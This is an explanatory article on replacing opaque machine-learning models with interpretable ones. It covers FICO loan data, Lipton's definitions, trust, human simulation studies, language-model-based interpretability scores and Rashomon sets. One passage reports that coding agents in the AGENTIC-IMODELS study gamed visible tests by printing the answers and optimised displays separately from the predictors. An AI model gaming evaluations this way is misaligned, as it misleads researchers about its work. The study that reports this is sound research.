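# Replacing opaque machine-learning models with interpretable ones: how to measure interpretability, when accuracy survives, and what it does for trust

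## Opaque models, interpretable models and what trust requires

Interpretable machine learning is the field concerned with predictive models that people can read. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, for example to estimate which borrowers will fall behind on a loan. Many such models predict well, but people outside the organization that owns them, and sometimes even those inside it, cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs. Researchers call these models opaque, or black boxes. An interpretable model is restricted to a form, such as a handful of rules, that lets people read how it computes its output.

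Lenders, hospitals and courts use predictive models to make important decisions about people. Someone deciding whether to rely on an opaque model may ask whether an interpretable one could do the same job and give better grounds for trust. Researchers use both "interpretable" and "trust" in several senses, and the answers depend on which senses they mean.

### One loan model in two forms

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, published loan data and asked researchers for an explainable model of default risk, according to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as about 10,000 applications by homeowners for a line of credit. Each application has 23 features, which are recorded facts such as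 the number of months since the applicant's oldest account opened. Models had to predict whether the borrower was at least 90 days late with a payment at any time in the first 24 months, and roughly half were. Data like these, with a row for each case and columns that are each meaningful on their own, are called tabular data.

A model for such a table can be a short list of rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sketches one for lending. With cut-offs filled in purely for illustration, it runs:

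1. If the credit history is shorter than 48 months and at least one past account went bad, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if at least four past accounts went bad, predict default.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment in the last six months and more than 20% of the accounts have a record of late payment, predict default.
4. Otherwise, predict repayment.

For example, an applicant might have 60 months of history, two bad accounts, a payment missed last month and late payments on 30% of her accounts. The first two rules do not apply to her, but the third does, so the model predicts default. Anyone can check this in half a minute and see what would have changed the result.

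A neural network takes the same features and combines them differently. A small one might have ten "hidden units", each of which computes a weighted sum of all 23 features and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1. A last step does the same to the ten results:

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_{p=1}^{23}w_{jp}x_p\Big),\qquad r=\sigma\Big(c+\sum_{j=1}^{10}v_jh_j\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

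Here $x_p$ is the applicant's value on feature $p$, and $r$ is the predicted probability of default. The letters $w$, $v$, $b$ and $c$ stand for 251 numbers in all. Suppose $r$ is 0.62 for the same applicant. No single one of the 251 numbers accounts for that prediction, because the missed payment enters all ten hidden units and its effect on each depends on her other 22 features.

Training means searching for the version of a formula that best fits past cases. To train the network, the computer starts from arbitrary weights, compares each prediction with what the borrower did, and scores the mismatch with a loss function. Chen and colleagues train their own model with the logistic loss, $-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$, where $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.62 has a loss of 0.48 if the borrower defaulted and 0.97 if she did not. The computer then shifts all the weights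 slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. To train a rule list, the computer searches over possible conditions and cut-offs.

A trained model bases its predictions on learned patterns, which are regularities in past cases. These patterns are associations and need not reflect causes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an example from lending. People can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't change their ability to repay. A pattern that held in past records can fail once applicants act on it.

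A model could also score well on its training cases by memorising them. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and count the mistakes on those alone, which gives the held-out test error. Chen and colleagues divided the FICO data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. A two-layer neural network averaged 73.1% correct predictions, a test error of 26.9%. A lender who predicted default for everybody would be wrong about half the time.

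### Complexity and secrecy

The network above is opaque because it is complex. Even a person with access to every weight cannot usefully explain how it reaches 0.62. A model can also be opaque because it is secret, even if its formula is quite simple. According to Lipton, a FICO technical report describes training the company's credit models with logistic regression (a single weighted sum turned into a probability) and cites interpretability as a motive. Yet Chen and colleagues point out that the calculation behind an applicant's credit score is proprietary, so the applicant cannot read the formula, though FICO's own staff presumably can.

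Rudin notes that an investigator examining a complicated but public model at least knows which variables go in and what form the formula has, and can analyse it part by part. If the model is secret, the investigator may not even be able to submit test cases. Rudin adds that a company that sells predictions has a motive to make its formula complicated, because outsiders could easily reconstruct a very sparse formula (one that uses few features) from its outputs.

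*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* counts technical illiteracy as another form of opacity. This form depends on the reader as well as the model. For example, a logistic regression that is clear to a statistician may be incomprehensible to a loan officer.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The lender can give the applicant a reason for her refusal in two ways. It can use a model whose computation people can read, in which case the reason is the computation, for example that rule 3 applied. Or it can keep the network and run a separate method on it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Lipton lists several kinds, including text written by a second model, pictures of which parts of an input matter, similar past cases, and simple formulas that approximate the opaque model near one case.

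Every applicant who meets the conditions of rule 3 gets a prediction of default, but a post-hoc reason such as "too many accounts open" carries no such guarantee. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* points out that the same model may have accepted someone else with the same number of accounts. Chen and colleagues describe notices like those that users of credit scores receive. A person may get congratulations for using less than 30% of the available credit, the lower the better, along with a warning that fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Each remark might be accurate about one feature, but together they leave the reader unsure whether to open more accounts, because neither shows how the score adds up.

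The terminology varies. "Explainable AI" mostly refers to post-hoc methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) uses "interpretable machine learning" for any technique that gives people an understandable insight into the data, the model or its output, which includes both post-hoc methods and models that are readable themselves. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, use "intrinsic interpretability" for the narrower sense, in which the model's own form is readable.

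### What "readable" can mean

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three properties it might refer to.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The four-line loan list easily meets this standard, but a list of a thousand rules does not, however plain each rule is. Lipton therefore concludes that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, since a large one may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He also notes that the term is ambiguous, because a single prediction can be easy to trace even when the whole model is not. A decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can contain 1,023 different questions, but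 any one applicant passes through only ten of them.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. A short model can fail this test if its inputs are hard to interpret. One of the 23 features in the FICO data, for example, is an "external risk estimate", which already combines several markers of risk. A one-line rule based on it would be simulatable, but the reader would not know what went into the number. Lipton also warns that the meaning of a part can depend on the rest of the model: the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

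Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but he saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Later papers treat the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a model generates its output. Its example is a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested, so a simulatable model has all three. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a hit-or-miss search that nobody fully understands can still produce a simulatable model, such as a four-line rule list.

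Billa and colleagues still used this vocabulary in 2026, when they compared sixteen interpretable methods. They classed decision trees as simulatable, nearest-neighbour models as algorithmically transparent, and linear and additive models as decomposable. Linear and additive models sum one curve per feature, and each curve can be plotted separately.

None of this is a general definition of interpretability, and Rudin thinks there cannot be one, because the useful restrictions differ between fields. For a loan table, sparsity usually helps, and so does monotonicity, the requirement that predicted risk never falls as a risk factor rises. For photographs, sparsity is close to useless. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They compare interpretability to predictive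 performance, which also has many measures, each suited to some purpose. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions that make a model interpretable to a particular reader as an open question.

### Stated trust, reliance and warranted trust

If the loan officer tells an interviewer that her confidence in the model is six on a scale of seven, that rating is her stated trust. An observer can measure her reliance by how far her decisions follow the model's output, especially where her own first judgement differed. Stated trust and reliance can differ, since an officer may say she doubts a model and still approve whatever it recommends.

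Warranted trust brings in the model itself. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea that trust requires risk: the officer can only trust the model if a wrong prediction would cost her something and she knows that it could happen. She must also trust the model to do something in particular, which they call a contract, for instance to predict defaults correctly or not to discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. (Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently, for trust in machines to which people attribute no intentions.)

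Under the causal definition, an experimenter can test whether people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it rises and falls with the model's quality. If the officer's confidence comes from a polished screen layout, it will stay the same when the predictions get worse, so it is unwarranted even if the model was good at the start. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a related distinction: trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

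Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways people can come to warranted trust in a model. In the first, the officer understands how the model reaches its output, and its reasoning matches what she already believes is good reasoning about loans. Both conditions have to hold, so a readable model does little for a reader who has no idea what to expect of it. In the second, she relies on results, such as a low test error or a good record in use. She is then trusting the test, which means assuming that last year's held-out applicants resemble next year's.

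Distrust can also be warranted, as when an officer reads the rule list and finds a foolish rule in it. Rudin and colleagues make this a principle of the field, writing that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself".

### Who has to trust the model, and with what

The developer wants to know whether the learned patterns will hold beyond the training data. Test error helps answer this, and so does inspecting the patterns. For example, if a longer credit history raises predicted risk, there is probably a fault in the data or the fitting.

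The danger for the loan officer is that a borrower defaults. She can learn little about a particular application from an average error rate, so she needs a way to tell when the model is likely to be right. She also needs to know what information the model leaves out, so that she can take it into account without counting anything twice.

A loan applicant risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than she deserves. She would check that the facts about her are correct and that the reason given is the real one, and she would want to know what she could do about the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues for explanations that make decisions easier to contest. Advising her on what to change is difficult because the easiest change depends on her circumstances, which the lender does not know. In Rudin's example, a refused applicant would have qualified with $5,000 less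 debt and 50% more savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week.

A regulator bears none of these losses, so in Jacovi and colleagues' terms it does not trust the model. It checks whether the model is trustworthy, often on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. In lending, it has specific requirements to check. Chen and colleagues (2021) report that financial firms must clearly explain refusals and that lending models must respect monotonicity. A regulator might also test whether the model performs equally well for different groups of applicants.

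### Three options for someone who holds an opaque model

The holder of an opaque model can keep it and study the patterns it has learned. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a short history of the field, describes two families of methods for this. Some analyse the model's components directly, which requires access to its internals. Others change the inputs and record how the output responds, so they need only the ability to submit cases.

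The holder can also derive a simpler model from the opaque one by running many applicants' data through the network, recording its predictions, and training a rule list to reproduce them. Training a second model on the outputs of a first is called distillation, and a simple model fitted to imitate an opaque one is called a surrogate. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate with 90% fidelity agrees with the network on nine applicants in ten, but the network may be wrong about them. Rudin objects to relying on surrogates as explanations for high-stakes decisions.

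Or the holder can set the opaque model aside and train an interpretable one on the original records. Rudin and colleagues write the task as a modified form of ordinary training, which in shorter notation reads:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \big[\,\bar{L}(f)+C\,P(f)\,\big]\quad\text{with a fixed constraint on the form of } f$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model and $\bar{L}(f)$ is its average loss over the past cases, as before. The penalty $P(f)$ might be the number of rules, and the constant $C$ sets how much extra loss the developer will accept to have one fewer rule. The constraint is a requirement, such as monotonicity, that the model must meet even if breaking it would improve the fit, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of permitted models. Chen and colleagues used this approach on the FICO data. They sorted the features into ten groups, gave each group a small readable score, and combined the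 scores in a weighted sum. Their model averaged 73.8% correct on held-out cases, against 73.1% for the two-layer network, though each figure varied by about two points from one test part to the next. Building a new model requires past records with known outcomes but no access to the opaque model, so it is possible even when the opaque model is secret.

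## Measuring and comparing how interpretable models are

The penalty $P(f)$ in the training formula measures interpretability by counting the rules in a model. A developer would normally start with such counts because a computer produces them instantly. Tests in which people try to predict a model's output are slower and cost more, but they measure readability more directly. Some researchers now replace the people in these tests with language models (programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer written questions).

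### Counting parts and operations

The usual counts for measuring interpretability are the number of features a model uses, the number of rules in a list, and the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of questions it asks about any case. Neural networks have no equivalent of rules or tree depth. But every model takes some number of operations to compute an output, so counting operations seems a natural way to compare different kinds of model.

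Suppose three models each use eight features. A decision tree of depth 4 makes a prediction with four yes-or-no comparisons. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, which takes eight multiplications and eight additions. A neural network with 16 hidden units does this once for each unit, applies a nonlinear activation function to each sum, then combines the 16 results the way a linear model combines features. That takes 16 × 8 + 16 = 144 multiplications, 144 additions and 16 activations.

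| Model | Operations for one prediction | Contents of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 4 | 4 comparisons | up to 15 questions and 16 outcomes |
| Linear model | 8 multiplications, 8 additions | 9 numbers |
| Network with 16 hidden units | 144 multiplications, 144 additions, 16 activations | 161 numbers |

The network is the most complex by either count. The tree takes less work for any one applicant, but the linear model is shorter to write down in full. The two counts diverge further as trees get deeper, because each extra level adds one comparison to a prediction but can double the size of the whole tree.

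Adding up operations also treats them all as equally hard. It's easy to see that 60 is more than 48, but most people need pencil and paper to multiply 14.2 by 0.37, and there is no agreed way to weight one against the other. The counting rules vary too. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted operations by tracing the program as it ran. Their software also counted a memory read and a check for the end of the branch at every question, so a case that ended at depth 5 came to 17 operations, while a hand count gives five.

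Counting a model's parts works better for comparing models of the same type than models of different types. If two rule lists use the same features and one has five conditions while the other has fifty, the shorter one is almost certainly easier to read. Even then, the count doesn't reflect what the features mean or how the model is laid out on the page.

### Having people run the model

Slack and colleagues tested whether operation counts predict how well people can run a model by hand. In an online study, 1,000 people each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree appeared as a flow chart and the other two as worksheets with a blank for every product and sum, so participants needed only arithmetic. The data were artificial and the inputs had names like a and b, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

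After computing one output, participants saw the same case with one input changed and had to give the new output. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half of the changes altered the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question. The results cover the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort.

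| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the network on changed cases is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These results fit the common view that trees and logistic regressions are more interpretable than networks. But more than a third of participants got the logistic regression wrong on the original case, even though it had at most five inputs and came with a worksheet. On that question, participants did not do significantly better with the logistic regression than with the network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar.

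Operation counts predicted participants' time better than their accuracy. Participants took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the networks required that many, so the data can't separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of model type.

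A test of interpretability should record how long readers take as well as their accuracy. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 people in all, in which more complicated rule sets slowed readers down without significantly reducing their accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone would have made those rule sets seem equally readable.

### Having people predict the model

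Showing people the calculations helps them simulate a model, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found, but someone can fill in a worksheet correctly without knowing how the model behaves in general. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested that general understanding. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Some students studied neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive, and others studied networks that predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

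In the forward test, students saw 16 example cases with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the network's output and predicted the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

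Several features of this design stop people from scoring well for the wrong reasons. In the forward test, students were never tested on the cases they had seen explained, since many explanations reveal the output. The first round was a baseline that let Hase and Bansal separate the effect of explanations from what students learned from the examples alone. Students had to answer on every case, so an explanation that covers only a few cases could not look better than it was. The forward test also contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. The networks were right more than 80% of the time, so without this balancing a student could have scored above 80% by giving the true answer and ignoring the network.

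Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the network's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, and only two clearly helped in any test. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around one case, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). The other method used a network that classifies each case by its most similar stored example and shows that example. It raised accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points (1 to 18). The intervals are wide, so some of the other methods may also work.

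Counterfactual questions can reveal when an explanation doesn't help readers predict a model's output on an altered input. In one case, a network classed a review as positive, and one explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the explanation no longer applied and gave its reader no basis for an answer. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers on this review were right.

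Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether the student then answered correctly. On reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Asking people whether they understand a model therefore can't replace testing them, though ratings may still be useful. The experiment mostly tested explanations of opaque networks, so its design is more useful than its results for comparing interpretable models.

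In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) raise another problem with simulation tests. The question and the picture of the model are often in different parts of the screen, so people can guess at a multiple-choice answer without looking at the model. Their own test uses models that generate images or curves from a few learned settings. A person adjusts these settings until the output matches a target, which is hard to do efficiently without learning what each setting controls.

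### A count weighted by people's answers

Tests with people are too slow to run on every candidate model during training. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, therefore used people's answers to build a better count-based measure of interpretability. Their online survey, sent to university departments and posted on Reddit and Twitter, covered 1,000 randomly generated mathematical formulas. Each question asked either for a formula's output on given inputs or about its behaviour as one variable changed, for example whether it stayed within bounds. The 334 respondents gave 2,672 answers and said how confident they were in each.

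Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structural counts and scored each group by the share of correct answers multiplied by average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to the scores:

$$\text{score (\%)}=79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_f-4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, and $n_o$ is the number of operations. Of these operations, $n_f$ are non-arithmetic, such as sine, and $n_c$ is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another. The formulas $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $\sin(\cos(x_1+x_2))$ are the same size, with five parts each, but the learned score is 77.1 for the first and 65.3 for the second.

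Virgolin and colleagues used this score instead of size as the penalty in a program that searches for predictive formulas. Among the most accurate formulas, those found using the score were typically longer than those found by penalizing size but contained fewer functions such as sine, and they had significantly lower test error on nine datasets. The researchers judged the readability of the results by inspection and did not test them on a second group of people. The score is based on only 73 groups of formulas and explains about half of the variation between groups left out of the fitting. It also applies only to formulas, so a similar score for trees would require another survey.

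### Language models as test subjects

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 variants of a simulation test. This cost only about seven dollars because the participant was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The test used opaque classifiers that sort texts, for instance biographies by occupation. The explanations listed concepts that a separate method had extracted from inside the classifier, each represented by a few words or a label. GPT-4o-mini first received a description of the task and, in some variants, the concepts that mattered most for each category. In most variants it then saw example texts with the classifier's outputs. It then had to predict the classifier's output on new texts, with no explanations for those texts.

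Explanations made no measurable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions when the categories had their real names. Poché and colleagues suspect that it ignored the concepts and sorted the texts itself instead of predicting the network's answers. When they replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its predictions. Even so, two of the five methods for extracting concepts ranked below giving no explanation. Two other language models produced similar rankings, with the same method in first place. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

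Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, applied the idea to models of tabular data, including ones meant to be readable themselves. They wanted models that AI agents can read when they analyse data on their own, and they call their measure the agent interpretability score. It works as follows:

1. Generate artificial data from a known formula, such as $y=3x_0+2x_1$ plus noise, along with a third feature that has no effect.
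2. Train the model on the data and print it as text. A linear model might print as $y=2.98x_0+1.97x_1+0.03x_2+0.01$.
3. Give a language model only this text and a question, for example what the model predicts when $x_0=2$ and the other features are zero.
4. Compare the reply with the correct answer, here 5.97, and record a pass if it is close enough.
5. Repeat with other data and other questions, and report the share of tests passed.

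Some of the 200 tests involve identifying the most important feature or describing how the output changes when an input rises. Others involve finding the input that would produce a given output, or working out predictions from models with thresholds and curves. Singh and colleagues had coding agents write new kinds of model and repeatedly revise the code to improve both the score on these tests and predictive accuracy. The agents worked with 43 of the tests, and the other 157 stayed hidden until the end.

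With GPT-4o as the reader, ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the hidden tests and a decision tree with eight leaves passed 66%. An explainable boosting machine, a well-known additive model, passed 49%. TabPFN, a large neural network built for tables, passed only 17% but predicted better than the other standard models. The best of the 467 models the agents produced did well on both the tests and prediction. One of them, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the tests and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

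Some of the agents' models scored high on the 43 visible tests and much lower on the hidden tests. When Singh and colleagues read the printouts, they found that many of these models printed the answers to the visible questions. Scores also depend on which language model reads the printout, so a score of 50% means little on its own. Scores from GPT-5.4, a later model, correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-4o, and scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.85, so the rankings largely held, but the scores themselves changed. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the explainable boosting machine's score dropped to almost zero, and the score of an opaque model made of many combined trees fell from 53% to 15%. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o would guess and was sometimes right.

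### Whether people can read what a language model can

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, and there are reasons to expect differences. A loan officer can see from an additive model's plotted curve that risk falls as credit history lengthens, but the language model received the curves as long columns of numbers. The explainable boosting machine's low score may therefore reflect the format more than the model. Linear regression also scored slightly above a small tree with GPT-4o, but the people in Slack and colleagues' study did clearly better with trees. That comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and questions.

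A more serious problem for readers of either kind is that eight of the ten agent-written models Singh and colleagues examined closely print a display that the agents optimised separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for instance, prints a single slope for a feature even where its actual prediction follows a bent line. The reader then sees a simplified surrogate, and a high score may partly measure how readable that surrogate is. The tests detect the mismatch only if it pushes an answer outside the permitted error.

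The score seems to track how useful a model is to AI agents. When Singh and colleagues gave four data-analysis agents a package of these models, the quality of the agents' analyses on 13 datasets rose by 8% to 73%, although GPT-4o graded them. For models that people will read, the reasonable use of such a score is to discard poor candidates before testing the rest with people.

### Scoring descriptions of single patterns in a network

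Nobody can simulate a large language model by hand, so researchers try to describe it piece by piece. They look for patterns of internal activity that occur when the model processes particular kinds of text. Researchers call these patterns "features", but they are different from the features that are columns in a table. A language model reads passages that activate a pattern and writes a description, such as "times followed by p.m.". The description is good if it predicts when the pattern is active.

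*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses several scores of this kind. For the detection score, a second language model receives the description and a mixture of passages, some of which activate the pattern, and picks out the ones that fit. If it accepts 8 of 10 activating passages and rejects 9 of 10 others, the score is the average of 80% and 90%, or 85%. A stricter version tests individual words within a passage. A description that is too broad, such as "times of day", can still do fairly well on detection. To catch this, the second model writes new passages from the description, and the clarity score measures whether they activate the pattern. The faithfulness score tests for a causal role: the experimenter amplifies the pattern or switches it off while the network writes, and the second model judges whether the description fits the resulting text.

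Boggust and colleagues also tested 24 AI experts on 12 patterns from GPT-2, an early language model. Each expert read a description of a pattern, either in ordinary English or in a compact notation that Boggust and colleagues had designed, then wrote three phrases that should activate the pattern and one near miss that should not. The experts did as well or better with the notation on 9 of the 12 patterns. One expert read an English description that mentioned the "p.m." format, took it to mean any time in the evening, and left out the "p.m." that the pattern needed. The notation spelled out "p.m.", and everyone who saw the notation included it. Boggust and colleagues leave open whether scores from language models reflect what people find readable.

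These scores apply to one pattern at a time and bear on what Lipton calls decomposability. A network may still be far too large for a person to simulate, even if every pattern in it has an accurate description. Researchers can also count the components in a circuit, the part of the network that suffices for one behaviour, to measure how much a reader would have to take in.

### A protocol for comparing two candidate models

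Suppose a lender has a rule list and an additive model with similar test error, and wants the one its loan officers find easier to read. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the readers, the display and the time they have. Loan officers should see each model in the form they would use at work, which for the additive model probably means plotted curves.
2. Compute outputs from the display alone on held-out cases and check that they match the outputs of the model itself. If they differ, the test will measure a surrogate.
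3. Use counts to remove needless rules or curves within each model, but don't use them to choose between the two.
4. If there are many possible layouts, screen them with at least two language models. Give the outcomes neutral names and keep the questions away from whoever designs the layouts.
5. Choose test cases that do not appear among the examples. For each model, include equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each outcome. Add questions in which one input changes, and let half of the changes alter the output.
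6. Assign officers to the two models at random. Have them predict outputs after seeing only example cases, then again with the model in front of them, and require an answer every time. Compare the improvement in the two groups, since practice should help both equally.
7. Record accuracy and time for every answer. Ratings may be worth collecting, but keep them out of the comparison.
8. Collect enough answers. If officers are right about 70% of the time, 100 independent answers per model give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference in accuracy, and 1,000 give about 4. The margin on a difference in improvement is usually wider, and several answers from one officer tell the lender less than the same number from different officers.

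## When an equally accurate simple model is likely to exist

Building an interpretable model takes time, so a developer would like to know beforehand whether an accurate one exists. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that it usually doesn't. Breiman had helped invent CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and random forests, which combine many trees. He believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes him grading trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

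Rudin uses an observation from the same 2001 paper to argue against this claim. Breiman noticed that many datasets allow many different formulas with about the same error, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of one crime. He used it to criticise statisticians who took a single well-fitting model as a picture of nature. Rudin argues that if many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple, so a strong Rashomon effect and an Occam dilemma should not occur together.

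Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simple models was too narrow, probably covering only linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, the predicted risk must rise or fall steadily with age, but the actual risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. An additive model can show this with a curve. CART chooses its questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best whole tree, so the B that Breiman gave trees applies only to CART.

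### The set of good models

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error is within a chosen margin $\theta$ of the best one's. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that belongs to this set:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \bar{L}(f)\le\bar{L}(\hat{f})+\theta\},\qquad \text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{|\mathcal{R}(\theta)|}{|\mathcal{F}|}$$

Here $\bar{L}(f)$ is the average loss on the training cases, as before, and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest average loss. Suppose a class contains 1,000 rule lists, the best misclassifies 26% of cases, and 40 lists (including the best) misclassify at most 28%. With a margin of two percentage points, the Rashomon set has 40 members and the ratio is 4%. For classes with infinitely many models, researchers measure volumes instead of counting models.

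Different methods reach similar accuracy on the FICO loan data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists seven methods that average between 69.7% and 73.8% correct on held-out cases. Six of the seven are within two percentage points of the best, including an eight-layer neural network, boosted trees (many small trees added together) and plain logistic regression.

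*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define a trade-off, which exists only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable model. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the margin $\theta$. Several of the experiments below use a margin of five percentage points, which for a lender with 10,000 applicants could mean 500 more mistakes. A developer should choose the margin based on how serious mistakes would be, before looking at any results.

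### Why a large set should contain simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, show how someone could infer that simple models exist without finding one. They take a complex class, such as deep decision trees, and a simpler class inside it, such as shallow trees. They treat models as points in a space, where two models are close if their outputs are similar. The argument then rests on three assumptions:

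1. Closeness: every good complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$.
2. Smoothness: two models at distance $d$ differ in loss by at most $Kd$, for some constant $K$.
3. Size: the Rashomon set is wide enough to contain whole balls of radius $\delta$, where a ball means all the models within $\delta$ of a central one.

Each ball is centred on a good complex model and contains a simple model, because every good complex model has a simple one close to it. The whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, so that simple model is accurate too. If 50 balls fit in the set without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 accurate simple models.

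The argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to the good complex ones. Because the loss is smooth, the simple model within $\delta$ of the best complex model has a loss at most $K\delta$ higher. If $K=1$, $\delta=0.02$ and the margin is 0.05, that simple model is accurate enough, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. The size matters for existence when simple models are further apart, say at $\delta=0.08$, because smoothness alone then doesn't guarantee a loss within the margin. Assuming that simple models closely approximate all the good complex ones is therefore close to assuming that an accurate simple model exists.

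Closeness fails if the simple models are all in one part of the complex class, far from the good ones. It is also harder to guarantee with more features. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite a result for approximating a smooth function of $d$ features by $N$ constant pieces on a fixed grid, where the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that error takes twice as many pieces with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten, which is far more than anyone could read. A tree's cut-offs can be fitted to the data, so it often needs fewer pieces. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider closeness reasonable for trees because sparse trees approximate deeper ones, and because any boosted-tree model is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that deeper tree may be unreadable, so the equivalence doesn't show that a short tree is close.

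Smoothness fails when a small change in a model makes its loss jump. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, and one of them counts as a mistake. The logistic loss, however, hardly changes between them.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated Rashomon ratios for 38 public datasets by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a margin of five points. The ratios they call large were around $10^{-37}$ percent, and the small ones were $10^{-40}$ percent or less, so almost all possible trees are bad even when there are many good ones.

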